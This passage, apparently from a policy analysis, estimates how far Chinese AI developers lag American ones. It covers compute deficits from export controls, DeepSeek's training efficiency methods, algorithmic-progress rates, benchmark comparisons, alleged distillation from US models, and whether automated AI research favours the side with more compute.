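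The effect is smaller when measured in years. If US compute grows 3.3-fold a year, a ratio of 10.6 is a lag of 2.0 years and a ratio of 4.8 is a lag of 1.3 years. Smuggling and renting therefore shortened China's lag by about eight months but left most of it in place.

Selling H200s on the scale McGuire described would have helped China more. If US compute grows 2.5 times in 2026, it will reach 36 million H100e. Adding about 1.1 million H100e from Chinese factories and 0.6 million from smuggling to the middle case would give China 4.7 million, and the US would have nearly 8 times as much compute as China. Another 3 million from H200s would have kept that ratio at just under 5.

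The new rule should matter less than that. IFP's projection implies that China would have had about 8.4 million H100e at the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented from abroad. If US compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year until then, it would be about 11 times China's total with the rented machines and 16 times without them. Even if the rule ended renting completely, it would therefore widen the US lead by about five months of US growth.

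But these totals probably understate how much training capacity China would lose. Many smuggled chips reach buyers in batches of a few hundred, which are hard to assemble into one large cluster. A Chinese developer renting abroad, though, could get thousands of Blackwells in a single data centre, already connected and running Nvidia's software. Huawei's chips could replace much of that compute for serving users, but they would be a poor substitute for it in training the next frontier model.

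## What the DeepSeek results show about doing more with less

A developer that can't get more chips can try to manage with fewer, and DeepSeek is the usual example. In December 2024 it released V3, a model about as good as the leading American ones of the time, and reported that training it cost $5.576 million.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or just under two months. Training the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000 chip-hours, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 5,000. DeepSeek estimated the cost of the total, 2.788 million chip-hours, at about $5.6 million by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

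The $5.6 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek said it had left out earlier research and test runs. If the final run used a fifth of the project's compute, the share that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest for Kimi K3, the whole project would have needed about 14 million chip-hours, or $28 million, not counting researchers' pay.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding chip-hours, but the figure is about what such a model should need. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so by the standard rule its pre-training took

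6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

The chips could have done that in 2.664 million hours at about 35 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, an ordinary rate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, and concluded that V3 had not evaded the scaling laws.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which reasons at length before it answers. *LLMs4All* (2025) rates it level with OpenAI's o1, which had introduced this kind of model four months earlier. DeepSeek built R1 from its existing V3 model, mainly by reinforcement learning, so it did not have to repeat pre-training. This later training could be cheap at the time. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax spent three weeks and about $530,000 on it for its M1 model, using 512 H800 chips.

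### How the methods work

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If the router keeps picking the same experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while the others sit idle. DeepSeek addressed this by adding an adjustment to each expert's score, lowering the adjustment when the expert had too much work and raising it when the expert had too little.

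This design explains nearly all of V3's advantage in its most impressive comparison, which is with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Llama took 30.84 million hours to train on H100s, 11 times as many as V3, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates it no better than V3. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text.

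Compressed attention saves memory and arithmetic on long texts. Attention is the step in which a model uses information from earlier tokens, and it normally stores two sets of numbers for each one. V3 stores a short summary instead and rebuilds the full numbers from it. Its successor, V4, also merges neighbouring tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Some layers of the larger V4 model combine every four tokens into one entry and read only the 1,024 most relevant entries. Other layers combine every 128 tokens and read all the entries. In a text of a million tokens, the first kind of layer reads 1,024 of 250,000 entries, and the second reads about 7,800. At that length, V4 needs 27 percent of the arithmetic per token and 10 percent of the memory that DeepSeek's previous model did. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* puts its memory use at about 2 percent of an older standard design's.

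DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit. Nvidia's chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast, and they take up half the memory. Rounding errors can build up and spoil the training, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. DeepSeek was the first to show that this works for a very large model. V4 goes down to 4 bits for most of its expert weights, though on current chips this does not speed up the arithmetic any further.

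DeepSeek also saved time by scheduling its chips to exchange data while they were calculating, which hid most of the delay from the H800's slow links. Nvidia had slowed those links to comply with the 2022 export controls, so this is a fairly clear case of engineers undoing the effect of a control.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers made R1 good at reasoning. The model attempts a maths problem or programming task many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely. Nobody has to write out worked solutions. DeepSeek's version compares each attempt with others at the same problem, so it does not need to train a second large model to predict how well the first should do. Most of the work is running the model to produce attempts, so compressed attention makes this stage of training more efficient too. The method is much harder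 to use where no program can check the answer.

### Chinese developers have used more compute as well

DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens and the smaller one, V4-Flash, on 32 trillion. The table gives the pre-training compute for both models and for other recent Chinese models. The figures for V4 and Kimi K2 come from Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Those for LongCat and K3 come from Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, who had to assume how much text K3 was trained on.

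| Model | Year | Parameters used per token | Pre-training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2024 | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 billion | 2.6 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat 2.0 | 2026 | 48 billion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 104 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

V4-Flash took about a fifth less compute than V3, and after pre-training it still beat a later version of V3 on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. But V4-Pro took three times as much compute as V3, and K3 took about seven times as much. Chinese developers have mostly used better methods to get more out of additional chips, not to do without them.

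### Does efficiency cancel the deficit?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes from V3 that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target. V3 supports that modest claim well. A stronger claim is that efficiency makes up for China's whole compute deficit. Researchers often multiply a developer's training compute by the efficiency of its methods to get its "effective compute", so a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips and ten times its efficiency would be level with it. V3 needed an eleventh of Llama's chip-hours and China has about a tenth of the world's compute, so the efficiency gain seems to offset the deficit almost exactly.

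Chinese developers could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute only if they were ten times as efficient as the best American developers at the same date. Llama was a poor standard for that comparison because Meta had chosen a design that uses every parameter for every token.

As Anthropic argues, American developers can also copy whatever DeepSeek publishes, which would restore their lead. DeepSeek described V3's design in detail and released its weights. DeepSeek borrows from others too. It trained V4 with Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights that came out of a public contest to train small language models quickly.

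The limited evidence suggests that American and Chinese developers use compute about equally efficiently. Magic, an American start-up, measured how well several models predict text they have not seen, which it could do only for models whose weights are public. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra took about a third less compute than V4-Pro, yet it predicted code and research papers about as well and worked maths problems clearly better. Magic also estimates that, compared with Kimi K2's training methods, K3's are 2.5 times as efficient and those of Meta's Muse Spark are 3.3 times as efficient. These comparisons exclude the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which keep their weights private.

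The other objection is that a cheaper model was due anyway. *LLMs4All* cites estimates of $50 million to $100 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released 21 months before V3. V3 therefore cost 9 to 18 times less, a fall by a factor of 3.5 to 5.2 a year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of perhaps 1.3 a year, which leaves 2.7 to 4.0 for better methods. The comparison is rough because the two costs may not cover the same things, but it puts V3 close to the whole field's rate of improvement. Keeping up with that trend is impressive for a company with few chips, but it doesn't make up for a tenfold deficit in compute.

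### From efficiency to a time lag

Suppose that the compute needed for some fixed level of capability falls by a factor *a* every year, and that everyone has access to the same methods. The leader has just enough compute to reach the level today. A rival with 1/*R* of the leader's compute will have enough after *t* years, when *a*^*t* = *R*, so

*t* = ln *R* / ln *a*.

A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 2.1 years late if *a* is 3 and one year late if *a* is 10.

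This formula holds the rival's compute fixed, which is too pessimistic about China. If the rival's compute also grows by a factor *h* a year, then *t* = ln *R* / (ln *a* + ln *h*). From V3 to K3, the compute used in Chinese training runs grew slightly more than threefold each year, so the table uses 3 for *h*. Its last column uses a fivefold deficit, which was roughly China's deficit at the end of 2025 after counting smuggled and rented chips.

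| Yearly efficiency gain, *a* | Tenfold deficit, rival's compute fixed | Tenfold deficit, rival's compute tripling | Fivefold deficit, rival's compute tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 0.7 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 | 1.0 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 50 | 0.6 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years |

DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning tests, which is at the low end of the delays in the table. But the rival still finishes second in every case. As long as both sides use the same methods, faster progress shortens the delay but doesn't change who comes first.

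### How fast efficiency improves

For some years the usual estimate of *a* was about 3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, based on a 2024 study.

More recent estimates are higher but very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one capability scale and got a central estimate of 6, with a range from 1 to 50. Counting only the most efficient models of each period raised the central estimate to 9. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the evidence and estimates 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Unlike most estimates, this one is meant to include progress in reinforcement learning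 and other training after pre-training.

The estimates vary so much because developers rarely disclose their training compute and benchmarks go out of date within a few years. Many estimates also rest on the assumption that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI's reviewer concedes that this assumption could have made one of his estimates up to nine times too high.

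Developers who are catching up may progress faster than those at the frontier, partly by training on a stronger model's outputs. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that followers' algorithmic efficiency might improve 60-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold compute deficit would mean a delay of less than seven months, even if the follower's compute stayed fixed. A critic in the comments considers 16- to 26-fold a year more reasonable, though perhaps still slightly high.

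The price of running models has also fallen quickly, but a lower price doesn't mean that training takes less compute. OpenAI says in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that its mid-sized GPT-5.6 model matches the earlier GPT-5.5 at half the price. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one on much more text, which may take more training compute. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that frontier developers train some models on up to 100 times as much text as would be best if only training compute mattered. Some published values of *a* are nevertheless based on prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3 to 4 a year that seem to confirm each other, but one of them is based on what users pay, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

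A range of 3 to 10 seems reasonable for *a*, so a rival with a tenth of the compute would be one to two years late, or less if its compute is growing.

### Gains that need scale

A developer with few chips may miss some of the gain, because some methods help more in larger training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

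The main experimental evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The efficiency gain from the same published idea was therefore about four times as large with thirty times the compute.

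MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found much smaller gains from most of the other improvements it tested, totaling less than tenfold over about a decade. A rival whose compute stood still and that could use only improvements of that kind would need more than ten years to make up a tenfold deficit.

That is too pessimistic about China, because its compute is growing. The experiments also left out better training data. When Patel and Han trained small models on successive years' public methods and datasets, they found that from 2019 to 2025 better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is about a 44-fold gain, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with fixed compute would need 3.6 years to make up a tenfold deficit. They also caution that many new designs helped mainly by letting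 developers use much more compute without the training breaking down, a benefit that small tests cannot measure.

Both sets of experiments used far less compute than the 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations that went into recent Chinese models. Only the large developers can measure how much a tenfold deficit matters at that scale, and they have published little about it.

### When efficiency could put China first

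China could overcome the deficit with a large advance that it kept secret. If its methods are *m* times as efficient as the leader's, the lag becomes ln(*R*/*m*) / ln *a*, which is negative when *m* is greater than *R*. With a tenfold deficit and *a* at 3, a secret twelvefold advantage would put China two months ahead, and a fiftyfold advantage almost a year and a half ahead.

Advances of that size seem possible, and finding them does not always take a huge cluster. In September 2026 Magic matched V4-Pro's pre-training with about one-fiftieth of the compute, in a run that cost around $500,000. It then spent about $4 million on a larger run, which produced a model that beat every open model Magic tested at predicting unseen text. The gains came from dozens of changes to the model, the training and the data, most of which Magic has not described. To decide whether to keep a change, it trained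 three models across a hundredfold range of compute and checked whether the benefit would last at larger scale.

Magic's lead over the newest models is smaller. By its own figures for code, it is about 12 times as efficient as Kimi K3 and nine times as efficient as Muse Spark. The run that matched V4-Pro at predicting text scored only 31 percent on competition maths after a little reinforcement learning. The finished V4-Pro scored 65 percent, probably after far more reinforcement learning. Magic's example is still a reason not to rule China out, because a Chinese company with few chips might make a similar discovery.

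DeepSeek would have to keep the discovery to itself for long enough to use it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that rivals eventually work out each major advance, taking eight and a half months to match the first reasoning model and about five or six to match the first good coding agents. A training run the size of K3's might take only about seven weeks on 50,000 of Huawei's newest chips, so there might be enough time. But DeepSeek would have to change its habit of publishing its methods. In the V4 paper, it even published two tricks for keeping training stable that it did not fully understand.

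For now, secrecy probably helps the United States more. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) revealed how OpenAI's pre-training had progressed since 2022, as measured by pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) then presented a similar curve for Anthropic and noted that developers rarely share such data. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

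Better methods may explain only part of that. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of ordinary research and a lot of extra compute at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this. But if American developers do have methods that China lacks, the formula implies a longer lag for China. A secret twofold advantage for the leader would lengthen it from 2.1 years to 2.7.

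China could also benefit from an advance whose gains stop growing with scale. Suppose a new method makes decisive AI possible with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and further compute adds little. China and the United States both have enough chips for that, so a shortage would no longer decide who came first, and Huang's argument about a threshold would be correct. Compute would still affect the length of the final run, but the difference might be small. A run the size of K3's would take only about six weeks less on 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s than on the same number of Huawei's chips. A Chinese developer that found the method two months before its American rivals could finish first even if it used only Huawei's chips.

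## How far behind Chinese models are, and why

The best Chinese models are roughly two to eight months behind the best public American ones. The gap is usually two to four months on broad indexes and often twice that on tests that developers can't prepare for. China's shortage of chips would suggest a longer delay, so Chinese developers must be making up for the shortage somehow.

### How to state a gap in months

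To measure a gap in months, analysts find when the leader first reached the follower's best score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models from different years. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. The model scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier.

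The lag grows each day until the follower releases something better, so by December 3 it had reached 93 days. It also depends on which release date is used. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched the model on October 23, 12 days before it published the weights. Measured to the launch, the lag was only 52 days.

These figures describe gaps that Chinese models have already closed. On December 3 the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knows when a Chinese model will match that score.

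A small error in the score can also change the estimated lag by months, because the leaders' scores rise in jumps. Epoch AI gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 three months before that. If K2.6's true score was two points lower, well within Epoch AI's margin of error, it was more than eight months behind instead of about five.

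### What the tests show

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's service. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so these measurements come close to comparing the two countries.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, both compare models' hacking skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several other results, including one from a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

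| Source | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 to 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index, average from January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| UK AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | 7 |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8 |

CAISI treated the models like students sitting an exam. It gave each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumed that the model would solve the task with probability

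*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results. V4-Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. This gap means that GPT-5.5 has more than ten times V4-Pro's odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

V4-Pro looked level with American models only two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. CAISI fixed its own list of benchmarks before it saw any results. V4-Pro came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three maths competitions. But it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, and 46 percent to 79 on a set of mostly unpublished abstract puzzles. CAISI weighted the five fields it tested equally, so its single hacking benchmark,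 where V4-Pro did badly, counted as much as the three maths benchmarks together.

An analysis of 17 benchmarks found a similar difference between public and private tests. For each benchmark, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between a closed model first passing each threshold and an open-weight model doing so. Across about 110 measurements, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The results were almost the same when counting only Chinese open-weight models.

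Part of that difference may come from how testers run the models. To keep their questions secret, they often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. But CAISI ran V4-Pro itself, reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores as a check, and still found an eight-month lag.

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. The 17-benchmark analysis found that it was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed.

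Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena's front-end coding tests. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that some analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* describes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

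K3 did much worse at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 got to step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models got past step 28. On a second test, with 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models took full control in about 20 cases and K3 in none. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public versions will agree to do.

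### What the figures leave out

Comparisons of open-weight and closed models can leave out Chinese models whose weights are private. In April 2026 this made no difference, because Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored slightly lower on Epoch AI's index than the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which came out on the same day. A Chinese developer could still have a better model that it has not released.

The same is true of American developers, and it probably matters more there. Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If an American developer tests a model for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese developer releases a comparable model three months later after one month of testing, the Chinese developer is six months behind. Public release dates are therefore a poor measure of the gap between the models developers can use themselves, which matters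 most if they use their best models for research.

Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to reliability. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are usually more robust than open-weight models with similar scores, especially when a user keeps giving them new kinds of problems. But Chinese models have improved at real work too. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

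### Why the model gap is smaller than the compute gap

At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly five to ten times as much compute as China, a lead of one to two years at the rate US compute was growing. The difference in training compute can be just as large. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Its more speculative estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, or 11 times as much. GPT-5 came out less than six months earlier and scored less than two points higher.

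Shared methods explain much of this. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that pre-training Kimi K3 took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. But K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-4 scored 126. That 32-point difference is four times the average gap between open-weight and closed models in early 2026, and it must have come mostly from better methods, better data and more training after pre-training. Many of those improvements spread between countries through published papers and open-weight models.

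Shared methods may even be enough to explain the lag on private tests. If training runs triple in size and methods become three to ten times as efficient each year, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute should be six to nine months behind. CAISI measured a lag of eight months. The lag of two to four months on some general indexes is harder to explain this way.

Tuning models to benchmarks probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. A developer can train on problems like those in a public test, or keep whichever changes raise the score, without improving the model as much at other work. According to Interconnects, Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than closed American ones do, because good scores help them raise money and find users. American developers also tune to benchmarks, so this explains only part of the gap between results on public and private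 tests.

Another possible explanation is that American developers spend much of their compute on serving users. Chinese developers also have users, which weakens this explanation. ChinaTalk estimates that more than three-quarters of the Chinese compute in use goes to serving them. But developers that publish their models' weights can leave some of this work to other companies. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open-weight models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to Cloutier and colleagues. When Fireworks runs a Chinese model, the model's developer doesn't use any of its own chips.

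More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, almost three months further behind than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What distillation contributes

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to one model, the teacher, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar ones. This saves the most compute on hard problems, because a model trained by reinforcement learning may need many attempts to solve one, while a student can start from the teacher's finished solution.

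A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They then further trained an Alibaba model on the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English. Alibaba's researchers later used OpenAI models to produce training material in other languages.

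These documents show that the practice is common, but many of the examples involve small models or narrow skills. The evidence about China's leading developers comes mainly from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, collects the company's allegations. Anthropic says that four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 28.8 million of these to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some customers reach Claude through "transfer stations", services that pass on their requests and hide who sent them.

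Nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts. If they are roughly right, distillation still can't replace pre-training. At a generous 10,000 tokens each, 44.8 million exchanges would contain about 450 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of the text DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. That is plenty to teach a model to reason, write code or use software, but only if the model is already capable.

The counts also don't match the quality of the companies' models. Alibaba allegedly took more than eight times as much from Claude as Moonshot did, but Moonshot has the stronger model. This is only weak evidence against the importance of distillation, because the figures cover only Claude and span different periods, and a few well-chosen answers may improve a model more than millions of ordinary ones.

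A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. SCSP estimates from Epoch AI's index that the gap shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The timing partly supports the two people's view, because the gap had narrowed to 3 points more than a year before the disclosures from which SCSP took its counts. But Chinese researchers were already learning from OpenAI's models in 2024, so some of the early progress may have come from copying.

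Distillation may explain why Chinese models are better at some things than others. The Decoder suggests it as a reason for K3's poor results in hacking. This would make sense if safeguards on public American models stop Chinese developers from getting those models' best answers about hacking.

### The crackdown of late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. In July 2026 US officials complained to Chinese regulators about distillation, and in September they publicly accused Chinese companies of doing it on an industrial scale. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitments.

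The American companies have also made their models harder to distil, which seems to have delayed at least one Chinese model. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same source said the new US rule on rented compute could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies with stalled flagship models.

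For Moonshot, the bigger threat is losing foreign compute. Moonshot's major releases usually come about six months apart, but people familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects gaps of a year or more if the rule cuts it off from foreign data centres entirely.

A longer wait between releases would increase China's average lag even if each new model started no further behind. If Moonshot's models start two months behind and it replaces them every six months, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next release and averages five. If it replaces them once a year, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Smaller updates between these releases, like K3.1 Pro, would reduce both averages.

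It is too early to see such an effect in the figures. K3.1 Pro came out before the compute rule, and the accounts of delays come from anonymous sources. Even without the bigger model, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 on November 23. It has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times that size.

Interconnects doubts that restrictions on distillation will decide how far behind China is. It expects the leading closed models to pull ahead mainly because their developers can learn from millions of people using them for real work. It also expects Chinese open-weight developers to be the first to have trouble raising money. Letting other companies run a model saves its developer compute but brings in little revenue or feedback.

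### Whether a follower can overtake

A developer that relies on copying will usually stay behind, because it can only learn from models it can use. Suppose an American developer spends three months testing a finished model before releasing it, and a Chinese rival then needs two months to collect the model's answers and train on them. The copy will be ready five months after the original was finished, and the American developer will have spent those five months on its next model. The rival could shorten its own two months, but not the three months before release. Stealing the weights of an unreleased model would avoid the wait for release.

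The Shanghai researchers who copied o1 also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

A student model can still surpass its teacher. A developer can combine the best answers of several models, or start with distillation and then improve the model by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro shows that a follower can add a lot after pre-training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model uses the same base as K3 and that Moonshot improved it mainly with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task.

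Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro launched above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but it did not pass every leading American developer. Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks the model fourth, with 55 points. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

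Some trends suggest that the followers could overtake the leaders. Mozilla found that the length of task that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But this is a poor forecast for developers that catch up by copying, because they will have less left to copy as they get closer.

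China could also catch up if American developers slow down, for example to make their models safer. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the present lag in months is therefore the wrong thing to measure. It divides Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own compute, talent and data and those that come from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and other channels. If American developers stopped releasing better models, Chinese developers would soon have nothing new to distil but could continue their own research. They would pass the best American model only if that research was good enough, and having fewer chips would slow them down.

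## Whether automated AI research favours whoever has more compute

Automated AI research would probably favour the United States, because automated researchers need chips to run on and more chips to test their ideas. The size of the advantage would depend on how far good ideas can replace experiments. Economists have estimated how far they can, using the records of four AI developers, and got opposite answers from two versions of the same model.

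### How AI can speed up AI research

Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones. Those researchers find further improvements, so progress can speed up without any new chips. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, and each later one takes more work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when the first effect outweighs the second. Progress keeps accelerating if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms makes new improvements arrive more than 1 percent faster. This happens when

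*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of new discoveries, *b* is how much AI's capabilities rise when algorithms improve, and *c* is how much those capabilities speed up research. For example, if *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.5, *c* has to be more than 0.8.

By one calculation using figures available in September 2026, each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for progress to keep accelerating. The actual gain had been about 9 percent a point since coding agents came out, and it was rising. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, automating all AI research would make it two to three times faster, according to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026).

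*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds a runaway acceleration on fixed hardware in 49 percent of its simulations. Tadepalli finds that this requires AI both to learn more kinds of research task and to do each task with less compute, and that fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. A runaway acceleration occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains and in none of the slowest fifth.

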